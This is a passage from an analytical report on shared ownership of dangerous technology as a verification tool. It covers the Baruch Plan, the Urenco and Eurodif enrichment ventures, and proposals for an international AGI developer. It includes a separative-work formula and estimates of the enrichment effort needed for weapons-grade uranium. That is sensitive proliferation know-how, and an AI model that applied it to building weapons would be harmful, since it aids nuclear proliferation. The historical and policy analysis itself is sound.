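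The consultants expected other evidence to come from the Authority's ordinary work. Its scientists would visit licensed laboratories as colleagues, and its engineers would see what power station operators were doing while advising them. The Authority would produce electricity itself, so it could learn where large amounts of power were going, which mattered because enrichment used so much. The consultants conceded that a cheat might camouflage one plant, but they thought a whole programme from mine to bomb would be so large that it "should be impossible to hide".

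Later events make that confidence look excessive. The first Soviet bomb test, in August 1949, surprised most American intelligence and military planners, according to Zaidi and Dafoe. Their surprise shows that outsiders can badly misjudge the progress of even an enormous programme. It does not refute the consultants, because the Authority would have had a right to enter Soviet territory, which the Americans lacked.

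The plan also relied on the belief that rich uranium deposits were few, which held up less well. *The Baruch Plan*, a study for Congress (Wu, 1972), recounts that Fred Searls, a mining engineer on the American delegation to the UN, already doubted in 1946 that anyone could manage all the sources. By the 1950s ore had proved more abundant than experts had believed, and Summerscales concludes that controlling the mines was no longer workable. The Authority would then have had to search far more places and rely more on finding reactors and enrichment plants.

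### Leased fuel and the denaturing assumption

The consultants did not want the Authority to run everything. They thought a complete monopoly would be hard to live under and would bring back some of the suspicion and deceit they expected from national plants under inspection. So the Acheson-Lilienthal report classes an activity as dangerous if it helps solve one of three problems in making a bomb: getting the raw material, producing enough plutonium or uranium-235 of suitable quality, or turning that into a weapon.

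| Reserved for the Authority | Open to countries and companies |
|---|---|
| Prospecting, mining and refining of uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium | Radioactive tracers in medicine and research |
| Enrichment of uranium | Small research reactors that use denatured fuel |
| Reactors that make plutonium, and plants that extract it | Power reactors that use denatured fuel, with some supervision |
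| Research on atomic explosives | |

Denaturing meant mixing plutonium or uranium-235 with another isotope, or variety, of the same element. The consultants believed this would make the material unsuitable for a bomb but just as good for a reactor. Chemical methods cannot separate isotopes of the same element, so anyone cheating would need another large installation to undo the mixing.

The Authority would lease this fuel rather than sell it. As the owner, it could set conditions on how the fuel was used and send staff into the buildings that held it. It would also approve reactor designs, which were to leave no room for ordinary uranium or thorium, because an operator could turn either into new bomb material. The consultants estimated that, with these precautions, a country that diverted the fuel from one power reactor might need two or three years to make a small number of weapons.

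The Acheson-Lilienthal report acknowledged that new methods might one day make denatured material usable in a bomb, and that the line between safe and dangerous work would need constant review. But its plan depended heavily on denaturing, which determined whether countries and companies could run about half of all atomic power. The report calculated that every kilowatt from a safe reactor required about one from the dangerous reactors that made its fuel.

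Other scientists criticised the idea of denaturing fuel soon after the report came out, as did General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project and sat on Acheson's committee. The UN Atomic Energy Commission allowed for denatured fuel only if the process proved feasible. In 1972 Wu wrote that nobody had yet demonstrated it in practice, and Zaidi and Dafoe describe it as technically impossible. Their description is too strong for uranium, because most nuclear power stations now run on uranium that contains too little uranium-235 for a bomb, although a country with its own enrichment plant can enrich it further. Plutonium has no equally practical diluent.

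Without denaturing, the Authority could have run all the large power reactors itself, which would have been close to the monopoly the consultants had wanted to avoid. Or it could have left the reactors to their national owners and sent many more inspectors.

### Plants spread out for balance

The consultants proposed to distribute plants and stockpiles so that no host would gain a decisive advantage from breakout, the open seizure of a shared plant. If five countries each host one plant of the same size, a country that seizes its own has a fifth of the world's capacity, and the others can respond by taking over the remaining four fifths. If it hosted three of the five plants, it would start with 60%, and seizure would be far more tempting. Balanced siting reduces G without extra monitoring.

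The consultants acknowledged that if one country seized the plants on its soil, the others would have a clear warning and could then take over the plants on their own soil and prepare for atomic war. This balance would deter a surprise attack because every host country could arm. If the arrangement collapsed, however, several countries would enter the arms race with working plants.

Balance could also conflict with economics. Plutonium reactors produce a lot of heat, which is most valuable near customers, and customers were spread unevenly among rival powers. The consultants wanted the Authority's charter to fix the principles for locating plants. In 1947 the UN Commission decided that the treaty should set the policy on location, and that the Authority could not, because it affected world security. This would have removed one of the most important decisions from the Authority's residual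 control rights. Planners would face the same choice over data centres under shared control.

There would have been no balance during the transition, because the large plants were all in the United States. The Acheson-Lilienthal report assures American readers that if the plan broke down in this period, their country would be "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons", which Soviet readers had good reason to find alarming.

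### Baruch adds penalties

Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, presented the American proposal to the UN Commission on 14 June 1946. He had resented the publication of the consultants' report, fearing it would make him a "messenger boy". He kept the idea of an Authority but made two large changes.

One concerned the mines. Mining executives told Baruch that international management would upset wages and be very hard to run, and one of his advisers argued that a country whose economy depended on mines with uranium as a by-product would never give them up. Baruch therefore offered the Authority "dominion" over raw materials. It would own all the uranium mined, but national or private mines could keep operating under its control. This weakened the red light, because some national mines would now be lawful and inspectors would again have to check whether all of their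 ore was going where it should.

Baruch's other change was to add penalties, which the consultants had left out as a political matter. Lilienthal admitted their plan was only a warning device, and he and Acheson argued that absolute security was unattainable. Baruch thought a warning was not enough. He demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for listed violations, such as possessing an atomic weapon, and he wanted to suspend the veto that lets any of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council block its decisions. The United States had supported the veto a year earlier, when governments were drafting the UN charter, because it would not let other countries order American forces into action.

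In terms of the compliance condition, the consultants had worked on p, the chance of detection, and Baruch wanted to increase L, the loss that follows. He was right that L mattered, because detection deters nobody if no one acts on it. But it is doubtful that abolishing the veto would have increased L. Acheson, the columnist Walter Lippmann and Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, all considered the veto irrelevant. Wallace argued that if a great power broke the treaty, the other signatories would be free to act, and even to declare war, whatever the Security Council did. If they were unwilling to fight, a vote could hardly have forced them. Zaidi and Dafoe agree that the veto was strategically irrelevant, and suggest that Baruch had stressed it so much in public that he could no longer compromise.

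### The Soviet reply

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered on 19 June with a proposal that reversed the order of steps in the American plan. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks, and then work out a system of control.

| | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium mines | The Authority owns or leases deposits and does all the mining | National and private mines may continue under the Authority's control | No international owner |
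| Dangerous plants | The Authority owns and runs them | The Authority owns or controls them | No international owner |
| Penalties | Left to governments | Immediate, with no veto | Under each country's own laws; the veto stays |
| American bombs | Given up at a stage still to be negotiated | Given up once safeguards work | Destroyed within three months of an agreement |

Gromyko called international ownership "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable" and predicted the Authority would interfere in the internal affairs of states. He also said the proposed inspections were incompatible with sovereignty. Soviet negotiators later accepted periodic inspections of declared plants but refused to let inspectors live in the country permanently. A majority of the Commission complained that the Soviet negotiators virtually ignored the problem of hidden sites.

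The Americans and Soviets could not even agree on what it meant to destroy a bomb. The Americans cared most about who would control the nuclear material from dismantled weapons. The Soviet delegation would not discuss that question separately from destroying the weapons.

In December 1946, ten of the Commission's twelve members approved a report based largely on the American proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Security Council sent the matter back to the Commission. In 1948 the Soviet Union vetoed the Council's approval of the Commission's reports, and the talks ended in November 1949, three months after the first Soviet atomic test.

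### Why the talks failed

The most visible dispute was about who should take the first risk. President Harry Truman told Baruch that the United States should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that others could not arm, and American negotiators never said when that would be. The Authority, however, would start by surveying raw materials, including those in the Soviet Union. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States could have learned where the Soviet uranium was and then stopped the process, having given up very little. Wallace made the same criticism in 1946. He said that the Soviet Union had only two cards, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its ore, and that Baruch was asking it to show both at once.

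The American monopoly made it hard to find a fair sequence of steps, since one side had bombs to give up and the other had none. It also made the United States less eager for a deal. The US Army had shrunk rapidly after the war while the Soviet Union kept large forces, so many officials regarded the bomb as a substitute for troops. Officials also disagreed about how long the monopoly would last. Groves guessed 20 years, which gave anyone who believed him little reason to hurry. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two senior science administrators on Acheson's committee, had correctly estimated three or four.

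The Soviet government used sovereignty partly as a debating point, but it also had real reasons for secrecy. The historian Adam Ulam, whom Wu quotes, thought it wanted above all to hide how weak the war had left the country. A survey of mines and factories would have exposed this weakness. Americans also defended a form of sovereignty when they objected to handing over private mines.

Distrust made all these disputes harder to settle. In early 1946 the two countries were quarrelling over Iran and eastern Europe, and the public learned that a spy ring in Canada had passed atomic information to Moscow. Oppenheimer, whom Summerscales quotes, considered Soviet non-cooperation an essential part of the explanation but not all of it. He also blamed his own government for relying on UN meetings instead of approaching the Soviet leaders directly.

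Zaidi and Dafoe judge the failure "overdetermined", meaning that any one of several causes would have been enough. In their account, the US administration had lost whatever hope it had of an agreement by mid-1946, and both governments went on negotiating largely for propaganda. Stalin was committed to building his own bomb from August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. Zaidi and Dafoe admit that historians know much less about the Soviet side. Such a late recollection is not strong evidence, though the speed of the Soviet programme is consistent with it. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better policymaking would have produced an agreement without a radical change in circumstances, such as military parity or a more accommodating successor to Stalin.

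If they are right, the order of disarmament mattered less than the time spent arguing about it suggests. The negotiators could have paired the survey of Soviet ore with the closure of some American plants, which would have weakened the hidden veto. But the Authority's surveyors would still have had to travel all over the Soviet Union, and Stalin opposed such foreign missions. Exclusive ownership reduced the openness that an agreement required, but not by enough. The Soviet delegation would open only declared plants to inspectors, and the plan could not work without a search for undeclared ones.

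## Urenco and Eurodif: two joint ventures in uranium enrichment

After the 1946 plan failed, governments never again came close to putting the whole atomic industry under one international owner. In the 1970s, some western European governments tried something much smaller by sharing ownership of particular plants with friendly countries. Urenco (British, Dutch and German) and Eurodif (led by France) both sold uranium enrichment, which can produce fuel for reactors or material for bombs. The IAEA expert group that listed the five risks for shared facilities studied both ventures closely and found that they contributed to preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, though neither had this as an explicit aim.

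### Why one plant can serve reactors or bombs

Natural uranium contains 0.7% uranium-235. Most power reactors need about 3.5%, and weapons makers normally want about 93%. In a centrifuge plant, uranium gas spins at high speed inside cylinders, and the heavier uranium-238 drifts towards the wall. The operator draws off the slightly richer gas near the centre and passes it to the next machine. If the operator feeds the 3.5% product back in, the same machines will enrich it further.

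Most of the work of enriching uranium to weapons grade comes in the early stages. Natural uranium contains about 140 other atoms for every atom of uranium-235. At 3.5%, the level of ordinary reactor fuel, there are about 28, and at 20%, a level that research reactors use, there are 4. A plant that makes ordinary reactor fuel has therefore removed four fifths of the unwanted atoms. According to the IAEA group, producing 3.5% material takes about six-tenths of the work needed to reach weapons grade, and producing 20% material takes about nine-tenths.

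The standard formula for separative work, the measure of a plant's effort, gives the same result. If a plant turns F kilograms of feed into P kilograms of product and W kilograms of waste, the work is

S = P·V(x_P) + W·V(x_W) − F·V(x_F), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln[x/(1 − x)]

Here x is the proportion of uranium-235 in each. The table assumes that the waste still contains 0.3%.

| Material | Amount needed to make 1 kg at 93% | Share of the work already done |
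|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium, 0.7% | 226 kg | 0% |
| Power reactor fuel, 3.5% | 29 kg | 63% |
| Research reactor fuel, 20% | 4.7 kg | 90% |
| Weapons grade, 93% | 1 kg | 100% |

The total comes to about 200 units of work per kilogram. A common planning figure for one bomb is 25 kg of uranium-235, or about 27 kg of weapons-grade material, which takes about 5,400 units. In 2005 Urenco's three plants could do 6 million units a year, or an average of about 5,500 a day each, which on paper is enough for one bomb. But the operators would first have to rearrange the plant, and the IAEA group estimated that enrichment plants in general could take as little as a few months to produce enough material for a bomb. A hidden plant could be much smaller, as the group thought that the centrifuges needed for one bomb would fit in a good-sized conference room.

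### Urenco's three governments

Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany were all developing centrifuges in the 1960s. Each could have secured its fuel supply alone, but not at a competitive price, so they agreed to share the costs. Cooperation also helped because an enrichment plant on German soil was politically sensitive. The first German-owned capacity went into a joint Dutch-German plant in the Netherlands, run by an international team.

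The three governments signed the Treaty of Almelo in March 1970. The treaty, reproduced in the UK government's *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process* (1971), sets up a Joint Committee with one voting member from each government. The committee decides whether technology or equipment may leave the three countries, where major plants go, who may own the company, and how to handle secrecy and safeguards. It also judges whether customers are suitable, and can issue directives that the company must carry out. Managers and shareholders handle prices, contracts and profits, and the IAEA group found that this separation had never disrupted the industrial side.

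All the committee's decisions must be unanimous, so any one government can block a transfer of technology to a fourth country, and can also block an order for the company to stop an activity. The rule therefore protects secrets well but is much weaker at restraining a partner government.

The treaty also has an exclusivity clause, which bars the three governments from exploiting centrifuges commercially outside the venture. A government that wants to start a new commercial research programme must offer it to the joint company and wait up to four months for an answer. The clause applies only to commercial work, a limit that became important in 2026.

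The partners had hoped to develop a single centrifuge together. But each had already spent heavily on its own design, and in 1974 they agreed to continue separately. Until the early 1990s Urenco was in effect a partnership of three national companies, each able to design, build and run a complete plant. A reorganisation in 1993 put plant design in Britain, centrifuge manufacture in the Netherlands, and research and development in Germany.

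After that, a partner who left would lose much. Any government may withdraw with a year's notice and could keep its existing plant running, but it would have to recreate the two thirds of the industry that were abroad before it could develop and build new machines. In the compliance condition, this raises L, the loss that follows cheating. The prospect of that loss does less to deter a government that wants a few bombs quickly, since its existing plant is more than big enough. The treaty's rules on weapons, safeguards and secrecy stay in force after a withdrawal until the partners agree on replacements, but a government that has decided to build a bomb is unlikely to respect them.

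### Eurodif's single plant

Eurodif had five investors (France, Italy, Spain, Belgium and Iran) and one plant, in France. The plant used gaseous diffusion, and only France knew how to make the porous barriers that the process needs. Each investor's share of the enriched uranium matched its share of the investment, and the uranium was meant for the investors' own reactors. France managed and operated the plant.

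Investors in Eurodif therefore had a claim on the output but no control of the machines, a distinction that Hart and Moore draw. This was reasonable for a country that only wanted fuel. It was less comfortable by 2005, when France wanted to replace the ageing plant with centrifuges. Like Aghion and Tirole's uninformed owner, the other shareholders could vote on the change in principle, but they could not see a detailed assessment of the technical risks and had to trust France's confidential one. The IAEA group thought that partners with a lot of money at stake might find this unacceptable.

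### The five risks compared

| Risk | Urenco after 1993 | Eurodif |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion | Partners take part in management and operation, so a host needs accomplices or must deceive them | Partners have to rely on France and on outside inspectors |
| Theft of material | A few large sites to guard | One large site to guard |
| Spread of know-how | Staff in three countries work with sensitive technology | France shares none of it |
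| Parallel programme | Partners already know much of what they would need | Partners learn nothing, but receive fuel with six-tenths of the work done |
| Breakout | The host has a working plant but only part of the industry behind it | France already had nuclear weapons and would gain little |

The IAEA group credited Eurodif with restricting all the main risks, and rated it above Urenco as a model for non-proliferation. The risks were low partly because France had tested a bomb in 1960 and so did not need to seize a civilian plant to make one. If a country without nuclear weapons hosted the same arrangement, the danger of breakout would be close to that of an ordinary national plant, because there would be no foreign operators inside to raise the alarm. The group also warned that a plant in a country new to the technology could provide cover for a secret one, because the country could attribute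 suspicious purchases, research and traces of enriched uranium to the known plant.

Eurodif's fuel also posed a proliferation risk. On the figures above, about 0.8 tonnes of uranium enriched to 3.5% is enough to make one bomb after further enrichment, and a large power reactor takes in about 20 tonnes a year. A partner with a small hidden enrichment plant could save more than half the enrichment work by diverting fuel, so someone had to keep counting the fuel after it left France.

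Bruno Pellaud, who chaired the IAEA group, regarded scrutiny by partners as the fundamental benefit of a joint plant. But people who understand a plant well enough to notice cheating may also understand it well enough to help build another. Urenco accepted this risk to get more scrutiny, while Eurodif gave up most of the scrutiny to keep the technology in one place. The group concluded that Urenco's approach suits partners who have already developed the technology themselves, and Eurodif's suits partners who have not. Governments that wanted to share an AI developer would similarly have to choose between letting partners use a model and letting them learn how to train one.

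### The Khan leak

The worst leak in Urenco's history came in its first years. In 1972 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined a Dutch engineering firm that did research for the Dutch side of the programme, where he was assigned to translate German centrifuge documents. He left for Pakistan at the end of 1975 with designs and information about suppliers, led Pakistan's enrichment programme, and later sold the technology abroad. *Would Urenco's Sale Pose a Proliferation Risk?* (Hibbs and Rengifo, 2013) traces the technology to secret programmes in Pakistan, Libya and Iran, and adds that Iraqi agents also stole Urenco technology. Iran had learned nothing about enrichment from its investment in Eurodif, but it acquired centrifuge technology that came from Urenco's programme.

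Joint ownership was only partly to blame for Khan's theft. The Netherlands had its own centrifuge programme before Urenco existed, with subcontractors and the usual security problems, and a spy could have stolen Dutch designs from it. But cooperation brought German documents to the Netherlands for translation, so a single weak point exposed both countries' work. The Joint Committee could refuse requests to transfer technology, but this power did not prevent theft.

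The damage was also permanent, because the partners could not take back what Pakistan had learned. They tightened security afterwards, and since at least the mid-1990s they have shared a system for protecting information, which their police and counterintelligence services support. The Dutch remained the most cautious of the three. When the governments agreed in 2005 to bring France into the technology, the Dutch parliament debated the treaty at length before ratifying it.

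### Black-box centrifuges

That agreement, the Treaty of Cardiff, was an attempt to share machines without sharing the knowledge of how to make them. Urenco moved its centrifuge designs, research and manufacturing into a separate firm, the Enrichment Technology Company (ETC), and sold half of it to Areva, the French nuclear company now called Orano. ETC supplies centrifuges to both owners, which still compete with each other to sell enrichment. The centrifuges are supplied as black boxes, which means that an operator can run them without learning how to build them.

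The treaty on ETC, published in the UK government's *Collaboration in Centrifuge Technology* (2007), requires the four governments to make sure that no shareholder gets classified information by virtue of holding shares. A Quadripartite Committee supervises the arrangement, with one member from each government and the same unanimity rule as at Almelo. Each country also has an agency that must report any suspected leak to the others and investigate it. Grossman and Hart allowed that an owner's rights might include the right to audit, but here the governments have removed access to classified information from the owner's rights and kept control of it themselves.

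Hibbs and Rengifo found some "gray" areas in practice. Nuclear regulators needed some of the designs to judge whether a plant was safe, and the people assembling centrifuges needed some to do their work. When Urenco built a plant in New Mexico, ETC's classified information went to a small number of people at the American regulator and at Urenco's American subsidiary.

Black boxes ease the conflict between scrutiny and secrecy because an observer can detect cheating without knowing how a centrifuge works. A foreign colleague who measures the gas in the pipes can tell if it has been enriched to 20% instead of 4%. Fewer people also hold the sensitive knowledge, although this makes ETC's own staff a more valuable target for spies.

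Supplying centrifuges without sharing how to make them does not prevent misuse. An operator who does not know how to make a rotor can still reconnect the machines to produce weapons-grade uranium, and a host country that seizes the plant can take some machines apart to learn from them. The supplier can refuse to send spare parts or new machines, but this will take time to have any effect if the existing ones keep running.

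### Inspectors at both ventures

Both ventures relied on more than ownership, and the safeguards rules differed by country. The Treaty of Almelo requires safeguards at Urenco's plants and visits between the partners to confirm that the safeguards work. Urenco (2017) cites the standards of the IAEA and Euratom, the European nuclear agency, as evidence that its business is peaceful.

| Plant | Outside checks |
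|---|---|
| Urenco in Germany and the Netherlands | Euratom and the IAEA |
| Urenco in Britain | The IAEA, under an agreement that lets Britain withdraw material for military use; also Euratom until Britain left it |
| Eurodif's diffusion plant in France | Euratom, but no IAEA safeguards as of 2005 |
| The French centrifuge plant that replaced it | Euratom and the IAEA, whose safeguards are a condition of the Treaty of Cardiff |

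France had to accept IAEA safeguards at its new plant in return for the centrifuges. It also promised that nobody would use the plant to make weapons-grade uranium.

Centrifuge plants are awkward to inspect because the owner wants to protect trade secrets and the IAEA wants to keep its own inspectors from learning things that could help somebody build a bomb. At plants that declare enrichment of no more than 5%, inspectors check the uranium going in and out, and can enter the centrifuge halls at short notice to look for changes to the equipment, measure radiation and take samples of dust. Tiny uranium particles in the dust can reveal that a plant has enriched beyond its declared level, without inspectors having to open a machine. Inspectors checking on AI have no equally revealing sample to take from a data centre.

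No diversion of material from either venture's plants to a weapons programme has come to light. This is only weak evidence that joint ownership can substitute for inspection, because inspectors of some kind were always present and no host government without nuclear weapons was trying to get them.

### Shares that did not stay put

Both ventures began with fixed shares and had to change them when demand for nuclear fuel changed. Urenco's partners were supposed to invest equally in every plant, wherever it was. By the mid-1970s they disagreed about how fast to build, and the host country began to pay two thirds of a plant's cost, a share that later rose to 90%. When the host owns 90% of a plant, the foreign partners have much less reason to watch it and much less to lose if it closes. The partners eventually brought all the plants back under a single owner with multinational management.

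Eurodif permanently lost the balance among its partners. Italy had taken 23% of the output but then built fewer reactors than planned. Its contract still obliged it to take and pay for the uranium, so it sought to change the terms. According to the IAEA group, Iran was also unable to absorb its share, but it got back most of its investment. As the other partners reduced their stakes, France's share grew and the venture became less multinational.

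Iranians usually tell the story differently. The government that took power in the 1979 revolution abandoned most of the Shah's nuclear plans but later wanted the uranium. It never received any, and Iran and France argued for years over the money. Iranian officials have cited Eurodif ever since as proof that their country cannot depend on foreign enrichment. Both versions have some truth, since Iran had no working power reactor at the time and France had political reasons not to deliver. A shared supply gives a partner less reason to build its own plant only if the partner expects to get its fuel even after a quarrel. Iran's shares gave it no way to make France deliver the uranium.

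Urenco's owners also tried to sell. In 2013 the British government wanted to reduce its debts, and the German utilities RWE and E.ON, which hold the German third, wanted to leave nuclear power. The Dutch government agreed to a sale but insisted that the three governments keep the right to dismiss directors, approve shareholders and remove shareholders' voting rights. Possible buyers found these conditions unattractive. Hibbs and Rengifo argued that a sale would be fairly safe in any case, because the treaties give governments control of the technology, whoever holds the shares.

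No outside buyer took over, and the German government may now buy the utilities' stake. Insiders cited in Nieuws.nl's *Duitsland wil belang in uraniumverrijker Urenco kopen* (2026) say it is willing to pay €4 billion. According to German press reports cited in Stenlund's *Tysklands energiplan* (2026), the aim is to secure European control of a strategic fuel producer. *Ausstieg aus dem Atomausstieg* (taz, 2026) suggests that the government may also have military purposes. The treaty would still prohibit any help towards a German bomb, but a state owner would have interests in Urenco that RWE and E.ON did not.

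### Britain asks for military fuel

On 29 June 2026 Urenco announced that the British government had asked it to help re-establish a supply of reactor fuel "for defence purposes", meaning fuel for nuclear submarines. Britain stopped making highly enriched uranium for its armed forces in 1962 and has relied on the United States since. The United States ended its own production in 1992 and has been drawing on old stocks. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United Kingdom asks Urenco to support its military enrichment program* (2026) links the request to doubts about future American supply.

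British submarine reactors run on weapons-grade uranium. Under the Treaty of Almelo, the joint company may not produce such uranium for nuclear weapons or other explosives, but the treaty does not mention fuel for submarines. It also prohibits helping any country without nuclear weapons to get them. This constrains Germany and the Netherlands but not Britain, which already has nuclear weapons. The exclusivity clause covers only commercial enrichment, so Britain could build a separate military plant outside the venture. The Treaty of Cardiff adds no restriction on British military use.

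The Panel thinks the partners would probably object if Britain used Urenco's existing plant at Capenhurst, and expects a separate plant with ETC centrifuges instead. Neither treaty committee has explicit power to refuse Britain the machines. But the treaty's guarantee of supply would not cover a military plant, so the partners could still stop the sale by telling their representatives at ETC to vote against it. Such a vote would formally be an internal company matter, so the public might learn little about it.

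The partners seem unlikely to use this power. On the day of the announcement, the Dutch foreign minister wrote to parliament that when the partners founded Urenco, Britain had reserved the right to use the technology for national defence, and that the company is obliged to cooperate (Berendsen 2026, *Brief van de minister van Buitenlandse Zaken*). The Panel could not tell whether anyone had recorded this reservation at the time. The Panel expects no objection from France, whose own naval reactors use low-enriched uranium from its ETC centrifuge plant. Germany had made no public statement by July.

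The request shows how much depends on residual control rights. Urenco's founders banned bomb-making and commercial competition in writing and left everything else to the individual governments. The partner that had nuclear weapons kept more freedom than the two that did not.

In the UK Parliament's *Defence Nuclear Enterprise* (2024), Britain promised that the programme will respect the Non-Proliferation Treaty and Britain's 1995 moratorium on making material for weapons. But the fuel would be just as suitable for warheads, and the Panel points out that Britain would need to prove that none of it goes into them. Urenco, which has spent half a century keeping civilian enrichment separate from bombs, would then be helping to create a new verification problem.

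### A consortium with Iran

Negotiators revived the idea of a joint enrichment venture in 2025, during talks between the United States and Iran. The Iranians suggested that neighbours such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates could become partners in enriching uranium on Iranian soil, to the low levels that power reactors need. The Americans also proposed a regional consortium, but they wanted its plant outside Iran. Under the American proposal, Iran could have continued some low-level enrichment only until the consortium was working.

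The plant's location mattered more than the ownership shares. With the plant in Iran, Arab investors would provide money and perhaps staff, while Iran kept the machines and the experts. The arrangement would resemble Eurodif, except that the host had no nuclear weapons and was suspected of wanting them. If Iran expelled the foreigners, it would keep a working plant. Foreign staff who learned how the centrifuges worked might also take that knowledge home to countries that do not yet have it. The Emirates had already promised the United States in 2009 not to enrich uranium on their own territory.

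If the plant were outside Iran, Iran could not seize it but would depend on its partners for fuel, as it had with Eurodif. Iran's leaders rejected this and insisted on enriching at home. Black-box centrifuges would help little wherever the plant was, because Iran has been building its own centrifuges for years. It also kept its plants at Natanz and Fordow secret until others exposed them, so the partners would need inspectors with access to the rest of the country.

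Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, before the two sides had settled any of this, and went to war with Iran again in 2026. Negotiators have since dealt with more urgent matters. At the end of October 2026, Qatar and Pakistan were mediating a draft agreement on Iran's nuclear programme, shipping through the Strait of Hormuz and financial incentives, with China and Russia as guarantors, according to i24NEWS's *Draft US-Iran framework outlines possible transfer of enriched uranium to 3rd country* (2026). Iran's security chief has refused to send its enriched uranium abroad (RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*).

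On 15 November an Iranian foreign ministry spokesman denied any recent nuclear talks and said that Iran had no plans to suspend or reduce enrichment (Sputnik, *Iran Has Not Been Holding Talks Concerning Its Nuclear Program Lately*, 2026). Six days later the negotiations had stalled over the existing stockpile, and mediators were warning of renewed fighting (Webindia123, *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict*, 2026). The two sides had not agreed on a consortium or the site of its plant.

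## Proposals for a jointly owned AI developer

The main questions in the talks with Iran were where a shared plant would stand and who would run it. Proposals for a jointly owned AI developer differ on the same points. Most aim at artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the economically useful work that people do. Nobody has built such a developer, so the evidence consists of the designs, one real satellite consortium, and the record of shared nuclear plants.

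The Institute for Law & AI's literature review *International AI Institutions* distinguishes two kinds of joint project. In one, governments pool money and scientists while others remain free to compete, as at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. In the other, the project also has a monopoly, as the Atomic Development Authority would have had under the 1946 plan.

### Five designs

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose the clearest monopoly. Signatories would outlaw all other training runs above a set amount of compute and require cloud companies to block them. The consortium would start with models about as capable as existing ones and build stronger models only after proving the first ones safe. *Taking control* (2023) also calls for MAGIC, which would be the world's only AGI project.

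"CERN for AI" proposals are less drastic. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) proposes an EU institution for trustworthy general-purpose AI that would cost €30–35 billion over three years and compete with American and Chinese developers. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Martinet, Abecassis and colleagues) has the same aim for a wider group of mid-sized economies. It puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75%, China's at 15% and the EU's at 5%.

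Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar prefer the model of Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites. They tell its history in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adds a draft treaty, with the warning that its specifics are almost certainly off.

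Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, considers CERN a poor model because particle physics has little military use. Belfield sees the F-35 fighter program, which the United States leads and its allies help fund, as a closer model. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, would leave development to one or more companies and let people and governments around the world buy shares in them.

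| Design | Owners | Votes | Chips and staff | Users | Frontier training by others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Member states, by treaty | No rule proposed | One guarded site in a neutral country such as Singapore; vetted international staff | All members share the benefits, after safety checks | Illegal above a compute threshold |
| CERN for AI | EU and nearby states, Britain, Switzerland and Canada | Member countries have ultimate control | In-house teams, working with universities and companies | Licensees; tiers of membership protect sensitive technology | Allowed |
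| Intelsat for AGI | US 52%, eight other founders 15%, other countries and investors 33% | Governments, by shareholding | Half the chips in the US, half in other founding countries; AI companies do the work under contract | Members, and non-members that stop frontier training | Members need permission above 10²⁷ operations |
| Allied partnership | US government, allies and companies | The US decides after consulting the others | American sites under American security | Partner countries, by remote access or licensed copies of the weights | Allowed, but the project gets the newest chips first |
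| Open Global Investment | Private and public shareholders worldwide | By class of share | Company staff; data centres in several countries where security permits | Customers, within the host's export rules | Allowed, unless governments add a ban |

Bostrom points out that an AI project modeled on CERN or Intelsat would not by itself prevent rivals, and the original Intelsat did not. The Soviet Union launched Intersputnik in 1971, and other countries later put up their own satellites. Belfield's project could come close to a monopoly, because a company without the newest chips would struggle to keep up. Training on older chips would still be legal, however.

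### How Intelsat divided its votes

The United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat under interim agreements in 1964. Votes were allocated by each country's expected use of the system, estimated from international telephone traffic. This gave the United States 60.1% of the votes. New members diluted everyone's share, but a cap on their combined share kept the American share from falling below 50.5%.

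Fourteen kinds of important decision needed 12.5% of the votes on top of the American share. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so at least one European government had to agree. On budgets, contracts, launches and the satellites themselves, the requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days of deadlock, so the Europeans could not block a decision indefinitely. An American company, COMSAT, managed the system, and members had free access to the inventions and technical data. The United States had promised to renegotiate, and the definitive agreements of 1973 capped its vote at 40% and ended COMSAT's management by 1979.

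Under Forethought's AGI treaty, the United States could settle most questions alone with its 52%. Major decisions, such as deploying a model or releasing its weights, would need two thirds of the votes. The proposal also requires the consent of two thirds of the nine founding governments, but the text of the draft treaty omits this condition, which matters more than it seems to. Companies may buy shares but cannot vote. If they bought all of the 23% set aside for later investors, and the members counted only shares that carry votes, the American share would be

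52 / (100 − 23) = 67.5%

This is more than two thirds, so the allies would have no say in the decisions that the supermajority was supposed to let them share.

Bostrom's company might issue shares with 1, 10 or 1,000 votes each, which could widen the gap between ownership and control. If it issued a million one-vote shares and a thousand 1,000-vote shares, the holders of the 1,000-vote shares would have half the votes and 0.1% of the profits. Bostrom suggests that no country should own more than, say, 20% of the company. A government that bought a fifth of the one-vote shares in this example would get a fifth of the profits but only a tenth of the votes.

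### What a ban on outside training adds

A joint project helps verification most if no one else may do the same work. The 1946 Acheson-Lilienthal report proposed treating any mine outside the Atomic Development Authority as a violation, whatever its owner said about it. A CERN for AI would still let other developers train models lawfully, so an inspector who found a large training run could not conclude that anyone had broken a rule.

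Even a monopoly would expose violations less clearly in AI than it would have in atomic energy, because the members of MAGIC would keep their other data centres. Inspectors would still have to work out whether any of those was training a forbidden model, the kind of question that ownership was meant to spare them.

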